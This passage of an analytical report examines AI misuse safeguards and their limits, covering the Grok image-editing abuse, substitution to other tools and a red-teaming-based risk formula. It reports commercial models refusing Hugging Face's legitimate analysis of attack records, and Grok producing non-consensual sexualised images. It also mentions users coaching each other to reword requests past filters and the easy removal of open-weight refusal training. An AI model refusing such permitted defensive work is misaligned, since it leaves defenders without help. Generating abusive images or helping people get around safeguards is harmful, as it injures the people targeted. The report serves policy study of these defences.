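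Monitoring requires the developer to keep records, which reduces users' privacy. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Even with good records, a pattern of misuse takes time to appear, and the developer can't see what the same person does on another company's service.

Vetted access relies on information about the customer instead of the request. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was available to everyone. Mythos 5 had some of the safeguards lifted, and at first Anthropic gave it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

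Anthropic has since widened access. By November, organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for the latest version through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Approval can also unlock advanced security functions in some of the company's cheaper models, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Vetting helps when a classifier can't distinguish legitimate requests from harmful ones. A hospital's security team and a ransomware gang may ask the same question about the same software flaw, and the developer can tell them apart only by finding out who they are. Vetting is practical when a dangerous function has few legitimate users, most of them with employers and work that the developer can check. It can't do much about written scams, because almost everybody needs to write persuasive emails. Approved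 customers may also turn dishonest or lose control of their passwords, so developers have reason to keep monitoring vetted accounts.

Marks on AI-made content are the last safeguard, and they block nothing by themselves. A developer can attach a digital signature that records where a file came from, or add a watermark to the choice of words, the pixels or the sound. Bengio and colleagues report that people can remove or forge both fairly easily. A missing mark also proves little, because some tools never add one. Marks may help a platform label pictures or an investigator trace a campaign, but they add almost nothing to coverage.

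### Why fraud is harder to screen than weapons questions

Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous in almost anyone's hands, and few people have a good reason to ask for them. A developer can usually refuse these requests based on their content alone and let specialists with a legitimate need apply for vetted access.

A bookkeeper and a scammer might ask a model for exactly the same email, saying that an invoice is overdue and that the supplier's bank details have changed. The email is fraudulent only if the new account doesn't belong to the supplier, which the model can't check. When the requests are identical, d′, the sensitivity measure used earlier for human listeners, is zero, so a filter that stopped half of the scammers making this request would also refuse half of the bookkeepers.

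The safeguard then has to assess the user's stated purpose. Someone who asks for a convincing phishing email may say that she trains hospital staff to recognise them. This may be true, since the phishing trials in the previous section needed such emails, but a misuser can give the same explanation just as easily. Asking for a reason will catch some careless misusers, but the others will soon learn what to say.

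Much of the other help that scammers want, such as translation, is ordinary office work. A classifier can still catch a user who openly describes the fraud, and account monitoring can catch one who runs dozens of false identities from one account. But a careful scammer who writes to a few people a week may never look different from a small business.

Harmful images fall between weapons and scams in how easily developers can recognise misuse. A developer can often recognise a sexual image of a child from the picture alone, but a fake photograph of a politician may be satire or deception, depending on how someone presents it later.

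### How much protection varies between providers

Some developers block requests that others allow. *Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Safeguards* (2026) tested ten image generators and two video generators with requests for material that could damage public health, such as pictures that made vaping look healthy or sunbeds look safe. Of 1,000 requests for images, 521 produced a picture that reviewers judged potentially harmful. The share was 0 per cent for ChatGPT and 98 per cent for Reve. For the video generators, it was 52 per cent for Sora and 30 per cent for Flow.

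The topic of a request affected the share of harmful pictures less than the provider did. By topic, the share ranged from 43 per cent for requests that presented drinking in pregnancy as safe to 64 per cent for requests about vaping.

ChatGPT's result shows that a developer can stop simple requests of this kind, though the researchers only reworded their requests and did not test what a determined misuser could do. Reve's result may reflect its policy more than the quality of its filters, since a company may not regard a glamorous picture of smoking as misuse. Someone who picked one of the ten image generators at random would have got a harmful picture about half the time, or almost always if they knew which one to pick.

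In a simulated attack on a company network, the American standards agency NIST found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. But NIST also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop programs that exploit software flaws, so a criminal may get more use out of it than out of a stronger model that refuses to help.

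### From test results to an estimate of risk

Developers test safeguards by red-teaming, in which people pose as misusers and try to get harmful help. Shah and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that these tests can measure how hard it is to get that help, but that researchers still needed to work out how this difficulty relates to overall risk. Clymer and colleagues propose one way to relate the two as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated limit.

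Experts first write a set of requests representing what a misuser would need. The red team then tries to get them answered, and the developer records how many answers each tester obtains and how long it takes. A separate team measures how much time a ban would cost a misuser who had to get past the identity checks, and the developer adds that delay to the testers' times. A model of misusers' behaviour then turns the total delay into expected harm:

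**R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt**

Here R is the expected harm per year, a is the number of misuse attempts per year, and D is the damage from each success. The chance of success after t days of work is p(t), and f(t) describes how long misusers are willing to keep working. The developer calculates R with no AI model available, with an unprotected model and with a protected one. Safeguards change p(t) by making misusers work longer to reach the same chance of success.

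Suppose, using invented numbers, that misusers make 100 attempts a year and anyone who finishes the work has a 20 per cent chance of success. The work takes 20 days with an unprotected model, and getting around the safeguards adds another 100 days.

| | Days needed | Attempts that last that long | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 300 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Unprotected model | 20 | 60 | 12 |
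| Protected model | 120 | 6 | 1.2 |

Safeguards stop 54 of the 60 attempts that would otherwise have continued, so their coverage is 90 per cent. The protected model adds 0.8 successes a year, compared with 11.6 for the unprotected model. If each success causes $10 million of damage, the protected model adds $8 million of damage a year, which the developer compares with its limit.

That figure could fall sharply if someone published an easy bypass. If the safeguards then added only ten days of work, and 50 of the 100 misusers were willing to work for 30 days, the protected model would allow ten successes instead of 1.2. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testing to continue after release and developers to correct a growing risk within a month. When they simulated a sudden, complete bypass using example figures, risk took three months to pass the limit because misusers still had a lot of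 work to do.

The estimate holds only if the test requests represent what misusers will ask for, the testers are at least as capable as the misusers, and the model behaves in use as it did in testing. Clymer and colleagues consider a novice with less than $30,000 to spend, so they don't have to assume that the testers are as capable as an organised gang.

The calculation makes six further assumptions:

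- Nobody succeeds with less than two weeks' work.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are evenly spread.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- AI affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes.
- Safeguards delay misusers but don't change what they ask for or in what order.
- Misusers make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from making more.

Some of these are false, as Clymer and colleagues admit, but they argue that a developer can allow for this by choosing cautious figures.

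For fraud, caution alone can't fix the calculation. A scammer may need only an afternoon, and every additional message can reach another target. Scammers also work in groups and copy whatever succeeds, so their attempts are not independent. Fraud meets all three conditions under which Clymer and colleagues warn that this kind of safety case is hard to make: a few requests can do significant harm, there are many routes to harm, and harm can arrive before the developer can respond.

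An OECD analysis of 20 organisations, cited by Bengio and colleagues, found that few systematically compared their documented controls with real-world outcomes. Without such comparisons, even a careful safety case depends heavily on expert judgement.

### How much misuse safeguards stop

The coverage figures below are judgements, not measurements. They apply to models that developers run on their own servers and try to protect against the misuse in question. They exclude substitution, which the formula counts separately.

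| Type of misuse | Likely coverage, c |
|---|---|
| Detailed help with chemical or biological weapons | 0.90–0.99 |
| Sexual images of children or of identifiable people | 0.70–0.95 |
| Advanced hacking | 0.50–0.90 |
| Misleading pictures about health or politics | 0.20–0.70 |
| Fraud with a cloned voice | 0.05–0.50 |
| Written scams | 0.05–0.30 |

The range for weapons is high because classifiers have done well in long tests, and most people attempting misuse will be less skilled than the testers. It stays below 1 because experts have broken earlier versions of these classifiers. None of the tests above measured sexual images, so the estimate for them relies on how easy they are to recognise and on how completely ChatGPT blocked a different kind of harmful image.

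For hacking, the upper end of the range applies if developers combine classifiers, account monitoring and vetted access. Judging by Moonshot's test, the figure for data removal alone would be nearer 0.1, and perhaps lower, since a hacker may need only one working attack. The range for misleading pictures is wide because developers disagree about what to forbid.

The share of voice fraud that safeguards block depends mainly on whether the service requires proof that the voice's owner has agreed. A consent checkbox stops hardly anyone, so a service that relies on one belongs at the bottom of the range. For written scams, safeguards will mostly stop people who admit what they are doing or who send enough messages to reveal a pattern.

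## The Grok image-editing case: harm the target could not avert

The estimate that safeguards could stop 70 to 95 per cent of attempts to make sexual images of identifiable people assumes that the developer tries to stop them. In late December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI, which owned the social network X, gave X's users an image-editing tool with few working safeguards. Within days they were using it to undress women and children in photographs.

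### From the editing feature to the restrictions

xAI's chatbot, Grok, has a public account on X. A user who sees a photograph in somebody's post can reply with a request to change it, and the edited picture appears in the same thread, where the person in it and her followers may see it. As Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), making a fake sexual image of a real person used to take four steps: finding a tool, obtaining a photograph, generating the image in private and posting it somewhere. On X, one reply did the work of all four.

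The editing feature appeared on 29 December, according to Newswav. Two days later Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 Grok images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, a fourteenfold rise. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reports that by 3 January Grok's account had posted that there were "lapses in safeguards".

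On 9 January (still 8 January in America), X limited image creation to paying subscribers. Conger and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the number of images, but anyone who paid for a subscription could still make them. On 14 January, X announced that users could no longer ask Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

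The new rule did not cover Grok's own app and website. In June, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual images of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

### Quick bans and slow investigations

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia did so the next day, and the Philippines announced its own ban on 15 January. Before its block, Malaysia's regulator had sent X and xAI two notices and judged their replies "insufficient to prevent harm", according to Fortune (2026). Until then, the safeguards had depended largely on users reporting images after the fact, according to the Lowy Institute.

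None of the bans lasted long. On 21 January, the Philippines announced that it was lifting its ban after xAI agreed to remove the offending features there, according to The Sun Daily's *Philippines lifts ban on Musk's Grok AI after content changes* (2026). Malaysia had restored access by 26 January and promised close monitoring, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). Indonesia followed on 1 February, on condition that X kept its written promises, according to RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026).

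Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January and still has not reached a decision. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom concluded on 3 February that it had no jurisdiction over xAI in this case, so the investigation concerns only X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) reports that the regulator narrowed the case in October to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

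The European Commission's investigation of X under the Digital Services Act also began in early 2026 and was still undecided on 3 December. The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out that X has published three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

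A new EU rule bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and requires providers to build in adequate technical safeguards from 2 December 2026, according to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026). *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still reachable in the EU a day after the ban took effect.

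The bans brought promises within weeks, while the investigations have gone almost eleven months without a ruling. This doesn't prove the bans worked better, because X announced its second restriction amid worldwide protest, after two countries had blocked Grok and Ofcom had opened its case. Nobody outside the company knows which of these mattered most.

### How many of the images were sexual

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced on X in the 11 days from 29 December. An AI tool classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65 per cent, as sexualised, which suggests a total of about three million (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*).

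With a sample this large, chance could move the total by only about 30,000 either way. The Center's definition affects the total far more. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the Center counted any photorealistic picture of a person in a sexual position or in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, without looking at what users had asked for. A picture of an imaginary woman in a swimsuit therefore counted the same as a picture of a real woman undressed without her consent. The estimate of three million covers all sexualised images, so the number of non-consensual ones must be lower.

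The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the Center estimated a total of about 23,000. With so few cases, the margin of error is about a fifth in either direction. On 15 January, 29 per cent of those 101 images were still on X.

The New York Times made a lower estimate. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find pictures of women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 per cent of Grok's 4.4 million posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. Newswav reports that almost two million of the Center's three million images showed women, so much of the gap seems to come from the Center's decision to count men as well.

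Neither analysis measured consent, but some evidence suggests that non-consensual requests were common. The Guardian reports that a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts to Grok, and that nearly three-quarters of them asked for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. The sample is small, and the share depends heavily on how the researcher found the posts.

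### What Grok still produced after the restrictions

Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026, after both of X's restrictions had taken effect. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the images were still available in 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have requested and received a sexualised image of a real person. A human annotator confirmed 1,526 of these, or 3.05 per cent of the conversations with available images. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the image. Without those, the share is 2.94 per cent.

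Many of the requests would seem harmless if a filter checked them one at a time. Users asked Grok to open a shirt, make a dress transparent or copy a costume from a second photograph, and three-quarters of the conversations combined two or more kinds of edit. Fontana's team therefore recommends safeguards that check the whole conversation and its images together before anything is made public.

About 81 per cent of the targets looked feminine, and most conversations concerned a single person. Private individuals made up 22.7 per cent of targets, but this figure is rough because the model labelled people's public roles correctly only 52 per cent of the time. Fontana and colleagues call the figure conservative, since some targets with other labels may have been private individuals too. But the model could also have labelled minor online celebrities as private individuals, so the true share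 could be higher or lower.

### Why 65 and 3 per cent are not a before and after

The figures of 65 per cent and 3 per cent for abusive images come from studies that measured different things, so comparing them does not show that X's restrictions cut abuse by that much.

| | The Center | Fontana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 11 days from 29 December | 19 February to 27 March |
| Unit | One image | One conversation with an image |
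| What counts | Anyone in a sexual pose or revealing clothing | A real person, after an explicit request to sexualise them |
| Consent | Not assessed | Inferred from the wording of the request |
| Result | 65% | About 3% |

The definitions alone could produce a large gap. Suppose that 65 of 100 images show people in swimwear or less, but only 20 of those 65 came from an explicit request to sexualise a real person. For the same images, the Center's method would give 65 per cent and Fontana's 20 per cent.

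The users had also changed. By February only subscribers could make images through Grok's account, and many people who had joined in during the craze may have lost interest. Missing images can't explain much of the gap, because Fontana's figure would have stayed below 6 per cent even if all 1,436 conversations with unavailable images had been abusive.

A percentage is also a poor measure of total harm. If the subscription rule cut the number of images by nine-tenths and left the mix unchanged, it prevented nine-tenths of the abuse without changing the percentage. Fontana's 3 per cent cannot be used to estimate coverage either, because the study left out every request that Grok refused.

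A proper comparison would need X's records of requests, including refused ones, from before 29 December until well after 14 January, with a single definition of abuse throughout. It would also need figures for Grok's app and website, in case people moved their misuse there, and for a rival image tool that did not change in January, to show how much of the fall came from fading interest. Applying Fontana's definition to the Center's 20,000 images and the requests that produced them would be easier, but would give only a partial answer.

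X refused Fontana's team access to data for research in late 2025, and Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, accuses it of blocking the campaign group AlgorithmWatch's separate project on such images. Ofcom can compel X to hand over information, so its investigation may eventually produce better figures. For now, Fontana's study shows that the restrictions did not end the abuse, which continued throughout the five weeks and exceeded 4 per cent of image conversations on several days.

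### What the person in the photograph could have decided

Deborah Del Mastro could have hung up on her caller and called her daughter. A woman whose photograph a stranger gave to Grok had no similar chance to prevent the harm, because the image was already public when she first saw it. Being able to recognise a fake didn't help her either, since she already knew the picture wasn't real.

About the only decision the target made was to post the photograph. But a woman who posted one in 2023 could not have known what X would let strangers do with it in 2026, and politicians and performers can hardly keep their pictures off the internet.

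Teaching targets to resist deception would therefore not have prevented the harm. The people who misused Grok could have prevented it, as could the company that both developed Grok and ran the platform, and those who make and enforce the law. Apple and Google also had some power as app store owners. Engadget reports that by late January neither had removed Grok, although they had removed similar apps from other developers.

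### Teaching misusers, bystanders and targets

Education can also go beyond spotting fakes. Schools could teach potential misusers why such images are cruel and often illegal, bystanders could learn to object and report, and targets could learn how to get images taken down. In the first section's formula, the first lesson lowers A, the number of attempts, and the other two lower L, the loss from each, so any of them could reduce harm.

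Persuading misusers has an advantage over blocking them, because a person who no longer wants to make such an image won't look for another tool. If a safeguard stops 70 per cent of attempts but half of the blocked misusers go elsewhere, it prevents 35 per cent of the harm. Education that dissuaded more than 35 per cent of would-be misusers would prevent more.

That target is hard to meet. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Brigham and others in which Americans strongly opposed making and sharing such images, so a general campaign would mostly reach people who already agree with it. Attitudes did vary with gender and views on sexual consent, which leaves some room for persuasion, but a survey of attitudes can't show whether a lesson changes behaviour. The Guardian reports that X users coached one another on how to word requests. A lesson about consent would have to compete with that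 encouragement, though the coaching also suggests that objections from other users might discourage some people.

Fontana's figures allow a rough comparison between suspending users and educating them. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, about 4 per cent of everyone who had asked Grok for an image. Repeat requesters, 170 in all, produced 56 per cent of the cases, and nine users produced a fifth. If X had suspended each user after a first confirmed case, and nobody had opened a new account, the total would have fallen by about 45 per cent. Education would have to dissuade about 45 per cent of misusers to match that, assuming it worked equally well on casual and persistent ones. It might do better with the 669 users who appeared only once, some of whom may have been copying a joke without thinking about the person in the picture. A warning when they pressed "send" could reach them, but the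 platform would have to provide it.

Teaching targets how to get images removed also depends on the platform. In a 2024 audit that Fontana and colleagues describe, Qiwei and others reported sexual images on X through two routes. Within three weeks, X had removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity, but it quickly removed those reported as copyright breaches. Targets could therefore benefit from learning to file copyright reports, at least if they own the rights to the original photograph. But they must first find the image, then know to report it this way and do so while strangers are sharing it. X could spare every target that effort by handling nudity reports as quickly as copyright reports.

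## When blocked misusers turn to another tool

If X stops someone from using Grok to make a fake nude of a classmate, that person can go to one of the "nudification" sites that stayed online after the EU banned them. If most blocked misusers turn to another tool like this (a high s in the first section's formula), a safeguard can stop nearly everyone who tries to misuse one tool and still prevent very little harm.

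For fifty years, suicide researchers have studied whether people who lose access to one method use another. Their data are much better than the data on AI misuse, but a person in crisis differs from a fraudster in ways that affect how likely each is to switch.

### Household gas and paracetamol

In 1963 about 40 per cent of suicides in England and Wales involved household gas, which then contained carbon monoxide. Suppliers gradually removed the carbon monoxide. By 1975 almost no suicides involved gas, and the annual total had fallen from 5,714 to 3,693 (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988, *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*). In most other European countries, suicides rose over the same period.

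These figures give a rough value for s. Gas accounted for about 2,290 deaths in 1963. If nobody had switched and nothing else had changed, the total would have fallen to about 3,430. The actual total was about 265 higher, which is 12 per cent of the gas deaths, so s was about 0.12. The true value could be lower, because suicides by other methods might have risen anyway, as they did elsewhere. *The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) found that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group as the carbon monoxide level fell, but that suicides by other methods generally became more common, markedly in some groups.

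Other countries had less encouraging totals. The figures below come from a review of 62 studies from 26 countries, *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021).

| | Fall in gas suicide rate | Change in total suicide rate |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1962–63 to 1970–71 | 85% | −33% |
| Switzerland, 1954 to 1965 | 52% | −18% |
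| Scotland, 1962 to 1975 | 95% | −10% |
| West Germany, 1963 to 1976 | 97% | +12% |
| Netherlands, 1962 to 1973 | 97% | +31% |

In the Netherlands, gas suicides fell by 13.6 per million people, while suicides by other methods rose by about 34 per million. Even if everyone who would have used gas had switched to another method, that would account for only 40 per cent of the rise. In Scotland, the rise in other methods was about three-quarters as large as the fall in gas suicides, so many people could have switched. Clarke and Mayhew, in *Crime as Opportunity*, conclude that in both countries the rise merely coincided with the change in the gas. The Dutch figures support this conclusion better than the Scottish ones do.

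Paracetamol is a harder case because the law only made large amounts less convenient to buy. From 1998, British shops could sell the painkiller only in smaller packs. Lim's team reports that paracetamol suicides in England and Wales then fell by 43 per cent, with no sign of a rise in suicides by other methods. But paracetamol accounted for only about 3 per cent of suicides, so even a large fall in these deaths hardly changes the total.

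Researchers also disagree about whether the law caused the fall. Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, discuss an earlier analysis in which paracetamol deaths fell from 212 a year to 154. That analysis found little evidence that the law was responsible, and deaths from other medicines were falling too. Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, examined 20 systematic reviews and concluded that smaller packs reduced hospital admissions but had mixed effects on deaths.

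### Why organised fraud is different

Making a suicide method harder to access can save a life because suicidal crises are usually short. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* explains that a delay may last until the danger passes, and that people who switch methods may use one they are more likely to survive.

A fraud gang that is blocked from one tool will still want money the following week. The delay costs it some income, but it can use the time to test other tools, and once one member finds a good substitute, the rest can switch to it. The substitute may work just as well as the original.

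Clarke and Mayhew thought the gas story had lessons for crime because it showed that removing an opportunity can prevent even a deeply motivated act. That argument fits AI misuse best when the misuser acts on impulse. A man who asked Grok to undress a stranger as a joke may not bother with the extra steps that Fontana and colleagues note other tools require, but the nine users who produced a fifth of the confirmed cases in their study probably would take them.

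The gas suppliers also changed the gas in every home, whereas an AI developer can change only its own model. A misuser can switch to a competitor's model in seconds.

### How good the other models are

Open-weight models are an obvious substitute, because nobody can ban users from copies on their own computers. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only 93 days behind the leading closed models, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

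The gap looks wider for hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that two leading open-weight models it tested in mid-2026 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's hacking index. The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for.

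The open models' safeguards are a weak obstacle. AISI explains that people who have a model's weights can often reverse its refusal training easily, and safeguards hardly hindered AISI's own hacking tests. The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

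A gap of a few months protects people from some types of misuse more than others. Someone attempting an attack that only the newest models can help with may have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up. A scammer who wants a friendly message in good English doesn't have to wait, because open-weight models have been able to write one for years.

There is little evidence on which tools fraudsters use. Bengio and colleagues found that the use of AI in scams is well documented, but that systematic data on how common it is are limited. Many of the detailed cases come from developers describing their own users, so OpenAI's reports feature ChatGPT. The Cambodia-based network in one of those reports chose ChatGPT even though unmonitored open-weight models were available. ChatGPT was presumably better or more convenient, so losing it would have hindered the network somewhat, but this doesn't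 show that the network gave up after the ban.

### What happened on three forums for fake intimate images

The closest thing to a study of substitution in AI misuse is about places where people share images rather than tools for making them. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-made ones, without the consent of the people shown. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for such images, shut down after losing a service provider.

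In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for changes on three other sites: the anonymous forum 4chan and two sites they call A and B. For each site, they combined sections for other pornography into a "synthetic control", weighted so that its activity matched that of the fake-image section before the House vote. They attributed any later difference to the vote and the shutdown together.

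Activity rose on all three sites. Over the following 23 weeks, Website A's fake-image section averaged 737 more posts a week than its control, Website B's AI section averaged 103 more, and a 4chan board for sexual requests averaged 3,294 more. Two other sections of Website B showed no significant change. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board and found that 86 per cent asked for a fake sexual image of someone.

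The law and the shutdown clearly didn't suppress the activity, but it is less clear whether they moved it to other sites. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. The weekly increase on Website A alone was more than five times that, so former MrDeepfakes users can't account for most of it unless MrDeepfakes had become far busier than its average. Better image tools could have produced the same pattern, because they would have increased fake images without increasing the other pornography in the control.

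The timing also raises doubts. Website A's increase began in March, before the vote, and an outage had taken 4chan offline for 11 days in April. The 4chan result was as strong as the test allowed, but with only ten boards to compare, a result that strong would arise by chance one time in ten.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign that any of the three sites was taking images down, so their study is weak evidence of what an enforced law could do. It also can't provide a value for s, because the tools for making the images remained available throughout. Its best lesson for developers is that closing one popular service may do little while similar services stay open. MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum.

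### When removable safeguards are still worth having

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) uses a mathematical model to address whether developers should include safeguards in open-weight AI models if people can strip them out. The mathematical model separates two kinds of misuser. Sophisticated misusers, such as a state agency or an organised gang, can steal an AI model, find a foreign equivalent or remove the safeguards. Opportunistic misusers use whatever is easy to get. The mathematical model also includes defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

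Commey first asks how long each group would take to find a substitute if the developer kept its model private. The waiting times follow an exponential distribution, which means that the chance of finding a substitute in the next month is the same however long the search has already lasted. With a rate of λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of having found a substitute by time t is:

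**1 − e^(−λt)**

In Commey's example, sophisticated misusers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 and defenders at a rate of 0.70. After a year, 61 per cent of the sophisticated misusers have a substitute, compared with 50 per cent of the defenders. In this case, withholding the model would delay the defenders more than the people it was meant to stop. Opportunistic misusers have a rate near zero, so they lose the most from a restriction.

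The next step compares two open releases of the same model, one with removable safeguards and one with hardly any. Sophisticated misusers strip the safeguards, so they do equal harm in both cases. The safeguards still put off some opportunistic misusers, but they also get in defenders' way. They are worth including when:

**(δm − βfd − B) / ρ + I > 0**

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | share of opportunistic misuse that the safeguards deter | 0.62 |
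| m | yearly harm from opportunistic misuse without them | 0.62 |
| β | harm prevented by each unit of defenders' capability | 1 |
| f | share of that capability lost to the safeguards | 0.13 |
| d | defenders' capability | 1.50 |
| B | other yearly benefits lost | 0.06 |
| ρ | discount rate, which converts yearly amounts into a present total | 0.35 |
| I | reduction in the one-time cost of an irreversible release | 0.14 |

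With these values, deterrence adds 0.38 a year, while the burden on defenders subtracts 0.20 and the lost benefits subtract 0.06, leaving a net gain of about 0.13 a year. Dividing that gain by the discount rate gives 0.37, and adding the 0.14 gives a total of 0.51. The safeguards therefore do more good than harm, even though every sophisticated misuser removes them. This would still be true if they deterred only a little over a third of opportunistic misuse.

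All of these inputs are assumptions. Commey chose most of them to illustrate the model and gives no value for β, which is set to 1 here for simplicity. Commey also compared four release policies, including keeping the AI model private, at 2,048 combinations of inputs. An open release with safeguards came out best in 44 per cent of them, but the shares changed with the range of inputs, so this figure isn't the probability that such a release is best.

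Safeguards place some burden on defenders, and legitimate users who are blocked also switch tools. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Commey reports that commercial models refused to analyse the records of the attack because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own machines.

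The weakest part of Commey's argument is the distinction between sophisticated and opportunistic misusers. A sophisticated user who removes a model's safeguards can publish the result, and opportunistic users can then download a copy that refuses nothing. The share of misusers that safeguards deter could then quickly fall below a third. A developer should therefore keep checking for stripped copies after release, and Commey lists finding that safeguards have been removed as one reason to review a release decision.

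Separating the two groups also shows that a simple count of misusers can be misleading. Suppose a safeguard blocks 90 casual misusers who would each do $1,000 of harm and ten gangs that would each do $50,000. If nine of the casual misusers and nine of the gangs find another tool, only 18 per cent of those blocked have switched. But they account for 78 per cent of the harm the whole group would have done, so s in the formula should be 0.78.

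### Harm that needs no AI

Some misusers don't need an AI model. As Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note, people made humiliating sexual pictures in darkrooms and then in Photoshop long before AI. A scammer who can't clone a daughter's voice can call her mother, play a recording of another young woman crying, and hope the mother is too frightened to notice.

A safeguard can therefore prevent only the harm that the model adds. Suppose AI increases a gang's successful frauds from 80 a month to 100. Even perfect safeguards on every model would prevent only the 20 extra frauds, so s can't be lower than 0.8.

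Until recently, refusing to help novices with biological weapons may have prevented very little misuse, because AI models may not have been much help to them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with or without help from AI models. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. However, a trial of this size can miss a modest benefit, and a trial of novices can't show how much a trained biologist would gain.

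Developers were less confident at the time. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. The two findings are compatible, since a company may reasonably guard against a danger it hasn't ruled out.

The models in the trial are well over a year old. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in models' hacking ability in April 2026, but that progress may not carry over to laboratory work, where people must handle living material and notice when something has gone wrong. Newer models may be much better at explaining why an experiment failed and what to try next. If they now double a novice's chance of success, half of the successes among novices who use them are attributable to AI, and the same safeguards are worth far more than they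 were in 2025. A new trial with current models would be the best way to find out.

### How substitution changes the result

A safeguard prevents a share c(1 − s) of the harm, where c is its coverage.

| Substitution, s | Harm prevented if c = 0.9 | Harm prevented if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 72% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 5% |

When s is 0.9, raising coverage from 0.5 to 0.9 prevents only another 4 per cent of the harm. Keeping coverage at 0.5 and reducing s to 0.5 prevents another 20 per cent. A developer acting alone can't do much about s, because it depends on what other companies allow. For example, when ChatGPT refused to make a harmful health picture, the user could almost always get one from Reve. A safeguard can therefore prevent much more harm if every major provider adopts it than if only one does.

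Substitution also grows with time. If blocked misusers find substitutes at the rate Commey assumes for sophisticated ones, s reaches 0.2 after about three months and 0.9 after about two years and five months. If its coverage stayed at 0.9, the same safeguard would go from preventing 72 per cent of the harm to 9 per cent. In practice the change could be more sudden, because a new open-weight model becomes available to everyone on the same day. The delay still helps if people use it to fix software flaws or improve bank checks.

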